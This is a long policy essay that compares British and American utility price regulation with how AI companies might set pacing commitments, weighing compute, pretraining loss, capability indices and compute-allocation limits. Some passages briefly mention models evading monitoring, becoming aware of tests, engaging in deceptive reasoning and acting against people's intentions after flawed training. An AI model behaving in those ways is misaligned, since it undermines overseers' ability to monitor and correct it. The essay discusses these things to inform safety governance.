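The safe rate is what investors earn on something like a government bond, and the market return is what they expect from shares in general. Beta measures how risky the company is compared with the average listed company. If the safe rate is 2 percent and the market return is 7.25 percent, a beta of 0.95 gives a required return of 7 percent and a beta of 0.75 gives 5.9 percent. On £1 billion of shareholders' money, the difference is about £10.5 million a year.

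For the transmission controls that began in 2013, Ofgem chose a beta of 0.95. This was consistent with its earlier decisions but outside the range its consultants had derived from market data. The National Audit Office concluded that Ofgem had given too much weight to consistency and too little to recent evidence, which cost consumers at least £800 million across transmission and distribution.

The auditors thought several pressures might have contributed. Regulators at the time deliberately set returns on the high side because they feared that companies would otherwise struggle to finance investment. The return would also have been one of the most important factors in a company's decision whether to appeal. Ofgem had met privately with transmission companies to hear their concerns shortly before it finalized the controls. It later replaced these meetings with ones open to all interested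 parties.

The £800 million figure involves some hindsight, because the auditors calculated it using the 0.75 that Ofgem proposed for the following round, with an adjustment for debt. But the consultants had produced their lower range in December 2010, more than two years before the controls began, and Ofgem set that evidence aside.

### Output targets and the length of the control

Distribution companies expected to earn £890 million over the eight-year price control that began in 2015 from a scheme that rewarded them for reducing power cuts. The scheme had worked well since 2002, with power cuts falling by about half, and the companies had to spend some of the money on reliability. But they were already beating their targets when the price control began. Ofgem had announced the targets well in advance, which limited its ability to use newer data, and it had also increased the rewards.

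The companies could get easy targets here without lobbying, by improving faster than Ofgem updated its numbers. The ratchet effect explains why a regulator might be slow to tighten a target that a firm has just beaten, but the delay meant that customers paid for improvements they already had.

Halfway through, Ofgem considered changing the targets and rewards. It decided not to, because investors might demand higher returns in future if it appeared to break its word. The companies would also probably have challenged the changes, since Ofgem had defined the scope of the midpoint review narrowly at the start.

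The eight-year period made these errors last longer. If the £800 million accumulated evenly, the three extra years account for £300 million of it. Some respondents to Ofgem's 2010 consultation had warned of this risk. However, the longer period is poor evidence of capture, because Ofgem chose it to encourage long-term planning. The National Audit Office concluded that the networks had provided a good service at too high a price, with targets "too low" and budgets "too high", and that the longer period had compounded both mistakes.

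### Pass-through of costs

Pass-through is the share of a change in costs that customers bear. A regulator can tie an allowance to a market measure so that customers pay roughly what companies pay, but the companies profit if the measure is higher than their costs.

Suppose a company has borrowed £100 at a fixed 4 percent, and the regulator expects inflation of 2 percent. Customers pay 2 percent now, and the company's asset base rises with actual inflation, which customers pay for over later decades. If inflation turns out to be 10 percent, the company still pays its lender 4 percent, but customers owe the company 12 percent. High inflation in the early 2020s produced £3.9 billion of such gains, according to Citizens Advice's *Energy network companies pocket £4 billion in excess profits from cost-of-living crisis*. The charity, which officially represents energy consumers, had warned Ofgem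 in 2020 that companies could benefit from lower borrowing costs than Ofgem estimated. It attributes the gains to a misjudgment by Ofgem, but whatever the cause, companies had little reason to point out an error in their favor.

### Appeals

A regulator that expects an appeal has to defend every number with evidence, and the companies hold most of that evidence. An uncertain estimate that favors customers is easier to overturn than a cautious one that favors the company. Ofgem told the National Audit Office that regulated companies generally outperform their targets, and the NAO suggested that the regulator's burden of proof was part of the reason.

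In 2020, four water companies asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to redetermine their price controls. Oxera calculated that the CMA's provisional findings allowed shareholders a return 0.78 to 1.06 percentage points higher than Ofgem allowed for energy networks that December. Ofgem's figure was itself about a third of a point higher than in its draft, mainly because Ofgem had raised its estimate of the companies' risk. The gap shows energy companies what they might hope for from an appeal, though it does not measure what the water companies gained from theirs, because the sectors differ. In 2021, Citizens Advice called the appeals process "skewed in favour of the networks" in a statement republished by Wired-Gov.

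Appeals can also go against companies. In 2014 the Competition Commission used a lower beta for a Northern Irish electricity network than Ofgem had used for transmission, which contributed to Ofgem's decision to set a lower return for distribution companies.

### The £7.5 billion estimate and the industry's reply

Three years before the audit, Citizens Advice's *Energy networks making £7.5bn in unjustified profit over 8 years* put the overpayment much higher. Its estimate covers gas as well as electricity and has three parts:

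- £3.4 billion because Ofgem expected higher interest rates and government bond returns than actually occurred
- £3 billion because Ofgem treated networks as 90 to 100 percent as risky as the average company, when market data suggested 60 percent
- £1.1 billion because Ofgem's incentives rewarded companies that had inflated their cost estimates

This was a middle estimate. Citizens Advice's *Energy Consumers’ Missing Billions* gives a range of £3.5 billion to £11.1 billion, depending on how far the model adjusts each assumption.

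The Energy Networks Association, which represents the companies, rejected the modeling. It argued that Citizens Advice could not call long-term forecasting impossible while forecasting excess profits to 2023, according to AOL's *Ofgem price forecasts cost energy customers £7.5bn, says Citizens Advice* (2017). It added that network costs had fallen 17 percent in real terms since privatization. Ofgem also disagreed with the figures but said the report raised important issues. The association's *Energy networks respond to Citizens Advice research on utility regulation*, a response to later research, cited a 2015 competition authority ruling on the cost of debt as contradicting the 2017 findings.

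The industry's objection about long-term forecasting is strongest against the £3.4 billion, because many forecasters expected Britain to recover faster from the 2008 financial crisis than it did. *Out of step?*, by Frontier Economics, a consultancy that defends strong incentives for networks, makes this argument but concedes that Ofgem also miscalibrated the controls. The objection does not rebut the £3 billion for risk, because that figure rests on market data and the auditors later reached a similar conclusion about the same parameter.

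### The American X factor

In the United States, local telephone companies charged long-distance companies for access to their networks. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) capped these charges from 1991. As in Britain, the cap rose with inflation and fell by X. The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2003) records the changes.

| Decision | X, percent a year | What X represented |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3.3, or 4.3 for companies that wanted to keep more of their profits | Expected productivity gains |
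| 1995 | 4.0, 4.7 or 5.3, with similar choices | Expected productivity gains |
| 1997 | 6.5 for all | Expected productivity gains |
| 2000 | 6.5 until charges reached a target, then equal to inflation | Speed of the move to the target |

The 6.5 percent the FCC adopted in 1997 had two parts. The larger, 6.0 percent, came from data on how much faster the local companies' productivity had grown than the whole economy's, adjusted for differences in input prices. The FCC then added 0.5 percent to give customers a share of the extra savings it expected from price caps.

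Both sides went to court. In *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999), the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had not adequately explained either part. The FCC had identified a reasonable range of 5.2 to 6.3 percent for the larger part and picked a figure near the top. It had given less weight to an average that included a very low estimate for 1986, without showing that the estimate was wrong. It had also relied on an upward trend that looked like part of a cycle, and had given weight to AT&T's estimates after rejecting the parts of AT&T's method that made them different. AT&T paid access charges, so it gained from a higher X.

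The companies estimated that each tenth of a point was worth $23 million, and no one disputed this. Choosing 6.0 instead of the middle of the range therefore cost the local companies about $58 million. The court found only that the FCC had to give better reasons, not that X was too high.

The long-distance company MCI wanted the opposite correction, asking the FCC to recalculate the caps as if the new X had applied since 1991. The FCC had gone back only one year, and the court agreed that going further would damage incentives. It reasoned that price caps work because firms suppose that their efficiencies "will not come back to haunt them", an assumption that the ratchet effect undermines. The court also let the FCC stop making companies share high profits while still protecting them from very low ones, partly because the Constitution forbids confiscatory rates.

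While the FCC was reconsidering its number, six telephone companies negotiated their own plan and asked the regulator to adopt it unchanged (FCC 1999). The group included four of the five largest local companies and two of the three largest long-distance companies, according to the FCC's *Monthly Minimum Usage Charges Eliminated for Immediate Savings for Consumers*. The FCC adopted a revised version of the plan in May 2000.

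The plan kept X at 6.5 percent, but X no longer measured productivity. It only set how fast charges fell to an agreed target. Once charges reached the target, X would equal inflation, which froze the cap. With inflation at 2 percent, an X of 6.5 percent lowers the capped price by 4.5 percent a year, while an X of 2 percent leaves it unchanged. The FCC's *Access Charge Reform, Price Cap Performance Review for Local Exchange Carriers* (2000) projected that the local companies' revenue would be about $700 million lower in the first year than under the existing rules, but higher by the end of the five-year plan. The FCC expected the plan to end the argument over X for those five years.

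Consumer advocates challenged the plan. In *Texas Office of Pub. Util. Counsel v. FCC* (2001), a second appeals court upheld most of it but again sent the 6.5 percent figure back to the FCC for explanation. The FCC replied in 2003 that the figure was familiar and easy to apply, that nobody had proposed another, and that companies on both sides of the market supported it.

Local companies wanted high access charges and long-distance companies wanted low ones, so their agreement is some evidence that the number was reasonable. But two rivals can also settle their differences at the expense of someone absent from the negotiation. Households took no part when the companies drew up the first version, and the FCC acknowledged that it had served them less well. The revised plan still let the monthly charge on a household's main line rise from $4.35 to as much as $6.50 by 2003, though it abolished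 another charge and required the companies to justify anything above $5.

### Evidence against capture

American and British regulators raised X, which we would not expect if companies controlled them. The FCC's minimum X nearly doubled in seven years, and British regulators raised X for telephones, gas and electricity transmission at the first reset. In the second round of RIIO, Ofgem proposed cutting the return on equity by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points, and then by a further half point because companies so often beat their targets.

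Regulators also faced opposite pressure from the media. Littlechild describes an "overwhelming media demand for rate-of-return regulation" in the period before he reopened the caps in 1995. He had also tried to guard against capture. He proposed a single X for all the water authorities partly so that each company would have to compete with the others on efficiency instead of pleading its own case.

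This evidence rules out Stigler's claim in its strongest form, but a higher X does not show that a cap is tight. The first British caps were generous, so regulators could raise X and still leave it too low. A company that loses the argument over X can also recover some of the money through its asset base or its allowed return. Timing also matters, because newspapers reacted to profits that had already appeared, whereas the companies were involved while Ofgem was choosing the parameters.

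### Separating capture from honest error

A long run of errors in the companies' favor is suspicious, because honest errors should sometimes favor customers, but the direction of the errors alone proves little. Six of the nine electricity network companies expected to underspend. If each had an independent 50% chance of expecting this, six or more would do so about a quarter of the time. The chances were not independent, because all nine companies faced the same economy. According to Stanley, overestimates of safe rates have cost customers tens of billions of pounds in total, but the long fall in interest rates that Helm describes could account for much of that.

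A better test compares the number with what the regulator knew when choosing it. By this test, the interest-rate forecasts look mostly like error. Ofgem chose the 2013 beta after disregarding contrary evidence, so that number doesn't look mostly like error, but Ofgem's caution about investment is enough to explain the choice. Showing capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense would require evidence that the companies' own actions led to the choice, such as minutes of the private meetings and drafts from before and after them.

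The most useful evidence on cost forecasts would be the companies' internal budgets. If a company told Ofgem that a project would cost £100 million while its managers were planning to spend £80 million, it misled the regulator. If the forecast and the budget were both £100 million and the project cost £80 million, either the forecast was wrong or the company was efficient. Regulators can usually set a better number next time without proving intent, but they need to know which of these happened.

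### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies have the same information advantage as the networks, and probably a larger one. They own the models, run most of the tests and employ many of the people who could judge the results. When METR reviewed how fast research at Anthropic was accelerating, Anthropic supplied the evidence and decided how much of it the public could see. Ofgem could compare nine companies doing similar work, but the leading AI developers are harder to compare because they define even similar thresholds differently.

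The main difference from regulated firms is that an AI company making a voluntary commitment sets its own number, so it has no regulator to persuade. It doesn't need bribery or private lobbying, though these could matter once a legislature or an outside reviewer has a say in the number.

The ratchet effect can operate even without a regulator. If a company expects lawmakers to turn its voluntary practice into a legal minimum, it has a reason to promise less than it could deliver and to avoid beating its own target by much. California and the European Union already attach duties to what companies write in their safety frameworks, so the concern is realistic, although there is no direct evidence yet that any company has changed its numbers for this reason.

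Journalists and auditors could eventually measure the effect of a generous price cap in a company's accounts, but a generous safety threshold may produce no comparable evidence before a model causes harm.

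## Choosing what the number counts

A drafter has to choose what to count before choosing a number. In its pledge, OpenAI counted the compute it had secured by July 2023. In its policy, Anthropic has counted months and multiples of effective compute. British regulators counted average prices. If a promise is about the wrong quantity, a company can keep it exactly and still defeat its purpose.

In late 2026, researchers argued about this choice mainly when discussing pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Pacing is meant to give people time to learn how to monitor and control each generation of models before the next one arrives.

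### Four criteria and five candidates

A good measure is close to the commitment's purpose, so the number changes when the thing people care about changes. The company can't easily improve the number without changing its conduct. Outsiders can measure it, or at least check the company's measurement. It should also keep roughly the same meaning for several years, because most commitments outlast the models they were written for.

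These criteria often conflict. Nobody can audit an expert's overall judgment of how dangerous a model is, even though that judgment may be very close to the purpose. An electricity bill is easy to audit but a poor guide to danger. The table rates five candidates for a pacing commitment.

| Measure | Close to the purpose? | Hard to game? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
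| Training compute | Weakly | Fairly | With access to records | No |
| Pretraining loss | Partly | Only with auditors | On a shared text | Fairly well |
| Composite capability index | Fairly | Partly | For released models | Until models outgrow the tests |
| Share of compute spent on capabilities | Fairly | Depends on the definition | With an audit | Partly |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Very | No | Hardly | No |

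### Training compute

A limit on training compute caps the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The company can estimate that number before training starts, so it knows whether it will comply, and its chips leave records that an auditor can follow.

But a model trained with relatively little compute can still be powerful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A ceiling of 10^26 operations, the threshold California's frontier AI law uses to define the models it covers, would not have constrained most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. McCandlish added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, so outsiders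 can't reliably judge compliance without access to the records.

A compute figure also changes in meaning as better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred pretraining loss to compute.

### Pretraining loss and Pachocki's proposal

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as writing code and solving problems, and the training process rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage:

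loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 percent for the right token, and a loss of 0.70 to about 50 percent.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict text, and that developers should therefore use loss to compare progress and set shared safety standards. He accepted that the figures would help competitors but thought shared standards were more urgent. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and one recent model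 about 0.76, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026).

Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He also expected current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well, and models to become more aware of being tested. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

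He did not specify the first limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly clarified that this was not yet a specific proposal (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Most tests stop distinguishing between models once the models answer nearly everything correctly, but loss still can, because a better model can still predict the same text better. But nobody knows how far loss can fall, or which abilities will appear at which level.

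### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss and scored well above Anthropic's best released model on the company's capability index, which combines many tests into one score.

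Readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels, because each company measured loss with its own code. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report, explains this and gives the figures behind Kaplan's first objection, that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
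| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out, because nearly all the progress came after pretraining. Loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so it tracks progress better now, but a drafter can't count on that lasting.

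Kaplan's second objection is that a company could manipulate loss. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he argued that changes to training could worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was an evasion or a sincere attempt to build a better model.

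Even honest companies can get different losses from equally good predictions, because their models split text into tokens differently. If two models each have a loss of 1.2 per word, the one that uses 1.2 tokens per word has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the one that uses 1.6 has a loss of 0.75 per token. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix most of this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare such a text fairly easily.

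Anthropic therefore had an interest in opposing an unadjusted limit on loss per token. That interest doesn't weaken Kaplan's first objection much, because the objection relies on OpenAI's loss figures, although the capability scores are Anthropic's.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies could also spend the time they gain finding better ways to train. A company that stored up improvements while respecting the limit could then catch up very quickly once it was lifted or broken.

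Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems. He listed advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among the challenges, and his limits would use other measurements as well as loss. Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two scientists disagree mainly about how much to rely on loss.

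Larsen and colleagues would support a loss limit even in its simple form, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would gain time and developers could improve it later. But they also think reinforcement learning alone could plausibly turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a loss limit would not restrict the training that most needs pacing.

### Capability indices and the limits of tests

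A capability index measures what a model can do after all its training, so it includes the gains that loss misses. The index Kaplan used is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the method puts models and tests on a common scale, even when not every model has taken every test. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

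C is the model's capability and D is the test's difficulty. A model is expected to score 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty, 73 percent when it is one unit above, 99.3 percent at five units above, and 99.8 percent at six. The sixth unit of progress therefore adds only half a percentage point, which a few faulty questions could hide. The index stays informative only if someone keeps adding harder tests, and whoever picks those tests influences the result. Anthropic's version also includes internal tests that outsiders can't repeat.

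The units are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a step from 85 to 100 is not the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. A promise to limit the index's rise to ten points a year would therefore have no fixed meaning.

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. It is the length of task that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. But METR's tests were also running out of difficult tasks in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. A company that had promised extra safeguards at 24 hours could not have told from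 this test whether it had to add them.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's updated results, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker where success depended on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

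Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a computer can check automatically, which are also the easiest to put in a test. An index made mostly of such tasks can therefore rise faster than a model's usefulness for research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from capability indices with data from inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's models could handle in practice and 41 times what Google's could. Tasks that need judgment are closer to the purpose of pacing, but experts have to score them, which is slow and harder for outsiders to repeat.

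The choice of index can also determine whether progress appears to have sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four capability measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. A company that had promised to act when progress accelerated could have avoided acting by choosing the fourth measure.

### The share of compute spent on capabilities

A pacing commitment can also limit the work that makes models more capable. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the figures. He argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the restricted work on computers that nobody monitors.

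Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. Another 2 percent serves customers but also produces data for later training, so it counts toward capabilities, for a total of 66 percent. They would reduce this total to about 20 percent and use most of the difference to serve customers. In a post introducing the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year.

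The commitment then depends on what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still slow progress when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape it. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

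The simplest definition that meets all three counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield instead exclude some work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development, though they would drop either exclusion if it proved too hard to apply. They accept the extra complexity so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and so that outsiders keep access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do.

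When it is unclear whether a project should count, Westover and Sheffield prefer to count it. Wrongly counting a harmless project uses up part of the company's allowance. Wrongly excluding a project that speeds up AI progress is worse, because the company can then expand it without limit. They also pay little attention to activities that use very little compute, since misclassifying these hardly affects the total.

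Suppose a company promises to use at most 20 percent of its compute for capabilities, and its chips provide 100 million hours in a quarter.

| Activity | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 51 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 10 |
| Training and experiments to improve models | 18 |
| Training a model to grade other models' reasoning | 4 |
| Safety research with no effect on capabilities | 10 |
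| Idle | 7 |

The company calls the grader safety research because it can catch deceptive reasoning. But the grader can also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, which would make the next model more capable. For the same use of its chips, the company spends 18 percent on capabilities and keeps its promise if the grader counts as safety work, but spends 22 percent and breaks it if the grader counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen's definition covers work that helps both safety and capabilities, so it would include the grader.

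Under that answer, the grader and model training must share the same 20 million hours, so the company may drop a project that would have made its models safer. Excluding graders that never supply training rewards would protect the project, if auditors could check how the company used the grader.

A floor on safety spending needs the opposite rule. If a company promises to spend at least 20 percent on safety, doubtful projects should not count, because counting them would let the company do less of the work it promised. OpenAI did the reverse when it later described its compute pledge as covering safety work across the company. Under both rules, the drafter should resolve doubt against the company that made the promise. The grader may then fall outside both categories.

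The total matters as much as the categories. With the grader included, the company could return to 20 percent by adding 10 million hours of customer service, because 22 million is 20 percent of 110 million. It would keep its promise without slowing its research. A percentage suits a promise about priorities, but a promise to slow AI progress also needs a limit on the amount of compute.

Auditors can't remove all the uncertainty. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports a share of 18 percent could have a true share of 24 percent.

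### The share of AI research done by AI

The danger that motivates Anthropic's automated-research threshold is also one of the main reasons for pacing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives several figures on the company's pace of development.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | More than 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Code is only part of research |
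| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Staff estimates of their own output | Median of about 4 times, among 130 research staff in March 2026 | Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude judges the success |
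| Claude proposes a better next research step than the person did | 64 percent in April 2026, up from 51 percent in November 2025 | Includes only moments when the person had gone off course |

Anthropic acknowledges most of these weaknesses and thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the code also comes from work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Such work raises AI's share of the output, but it doesn't show that the next model will arrive four years sooner.

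A percentage of research is also misleading near the top. If AI did its share of a fixed research project instantly, the whole project could go at most 1 / (1 − share) times as fast. That limit is 5 times at 80 percent, 10 times at 90 percent, and 100 times at 99 percent. A rise from 98 to 99 percent doubles the limit, just as a rise from 80 to 90 does, though it is one percentage point instead of ten. Other bottlenecks, such as compute for experiments, would keep the actual speedup below these limits.

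Outsiders have little chance of settling such questions. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. A commitment based only on the share of research done by AI would therefore leave the company to judge itself on the quantity that is hardest to measure of the five. Figures for that share are more useful as a warning that someone should look more closely.

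### When to use two measures

A second measure is worth adding when the drafter can name a realistic case that the first one misses and the second catches. Suppose a commitment requires extra safeguards for models with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145. In Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5 meets only the loss condition and o3 meets only the capability condition, so replacing "or" with "and" would exempt both models.

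Suppose two measures err independently, and each misses 20 percent of dangerous models. An "or" rule, which applies when either measure flags a model, misses 4 percent of them. An "and" rule, which applies only when both do, misses 36 percent, because one miss is enough. The "or" rule also flags more harmless models. If each measure wrongly flags 10 percent of them, the "or" rule flags 19 percent and the "and" rule flags 1 percent.

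These benefits shrink if the measures fail together. A capability index and a time horizon may both depend on similar tests, so *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns that a shared measurement error could explain why both show faster progress in 2024. For pacing, a better pair is a limit on compute used for capabilities and an index of what the finished models can do. The index can detect progress from better algorithms, which the compute limit misses, and the compute limit still works when models become too capable for the tests to measure. Both need auditors, however, because a company that can hide compute can probably also hide a model.

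Each extra measure has its own definitions, base and review date, so the company has more parameters to loosen and readers have more to follow. Readers may judge the whole commitment by its most familiar number, as critics of Britain's 1994 electricity caps did. An AI company that exceeds one limit could also advertise that it stayed within the other. One measure is usually enough when the purpose is easy to count, as with a promise to fund a stated amount of research.

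A drafter who needs a second measure can make it trigger an outside review and keep the first as the only binding limit, so the public still has only one number to check. For example, if a company stayed within its compute limit but its models' scores rose unusually fast, the reviewer would have to find out why.

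## Choosing whether and how the number moves over time

After choosing what to count, a drafter decides whether the number should change over time. Keeping it fixed amounts to predicting that nothing relevant will change before the next review, even though it looks like the cautious choice.

### Four designs

In the table, N is the starting number, t is the number of years since the start, g is a rate written into the commitment, and I is a published index.

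| Design | Number after t years | Protects against | Exposed to | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | N | A badly chosen or manipulated escalator | Every change in the world | Short promises, money ceilings, triggers with a dated baseline |
| Fixed schedule | N × (1 + g)^t | Uncertainty about the future number | Wrong forecasts | Floors and triggers that should tighten at a known pace |
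| Index | N × I(t) / I(0) | Changes that the index measures | Faults in the index, and changes it doesn't measure | Money floors, and ceilings that should keep their real value |
| Index with a correction | As for an index, plus or minus a set percentage each year | The same changes, and a steady gap between the index and the purpose | Bargaining over the correction, and a gap that changes | Long-running floors and ceilings with regular reviews |

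Suppose the drafters of the invented pledge to spend at least $100 million a year on safety research expected consumer prices to rise 3 percent a year and research costs to rise 10 percent. They could raise the minimum each year by a fixed 10 percent, by consumer price inflation, or by consumer price inflation plus 7 percentage points. The next table shows how much research the pledge would buy after five years under each design, as a percentage of the original amount.

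| Design | Forecast is right (prices 3%, costs 10%) | Inflation rises (prices 8%, costs 15%) | Research costs surge (prices 3%, costs 30%) | Costs only match prices (both 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 62 | 50 | 27 | 86 |
| 10 percent schedule | 100 | 80 | 43 | 139 |
| Price index | 72 | 73 | 31 | 100 |
| Price index plus 7 points | 100 | 100 | 43 | 139 |

The corrected index does best when inflation rises, because research costs still grow seven points faster than prices. When that gap changes, the corrected index does no better than the schedule. None of the designs keeps up with a surge in research costs, because a consumer price index barely reflects what AI researchers and chips cost.

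A fixed number looks much better for a ceiling. Inflation makes a fixed money ceiling stricter, so the promisor has to ask for a change and explain it. The ceiling may eventually become absurdly low, as the $10 limit on veterans' legal fees did, so it needs an end date. A schedule is riskier because it keeps raising the ceiling whether or not the reason for raising it still holds. OpenAI's profit cap reportedly had such a schedule, rising 20 percent a year.

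A trigger can stay fixed if it refers to something in the past. Anthropic's comparison with the best models of 2023 will mean much the same in 2030 if someone keeps those models available for testing. A trigger that refers to an input, such as compute, is less stable.

### A compute threshold that stays still

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, applies to "frontier models". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law defines these as general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk.

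Both laws use compute as a stand-in for capability, but the same compute buys more capability every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much more. They combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score and assumed this relationship:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models in each family used the same methods at different sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Capability therefore stays the same if ln(compute) falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a sixth of what it was a year earlier.

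At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, 2.8 × 10^24 after two years and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. The count would drop below California's threshold immediately and below the EU's, which is ten times lower, in about 15 months.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes training after pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it can be compared directly with California's definition of a frontier model. These Claude models don't meet that definition, although some were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

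The disclosure doesn't confirm the sixfold rate, because "under 10^26" is only an upper bound. It also doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the largest Claude models used more than 10^26. But the duties that SB 53 attaches to individual frontier models would not cover models below the threshold.

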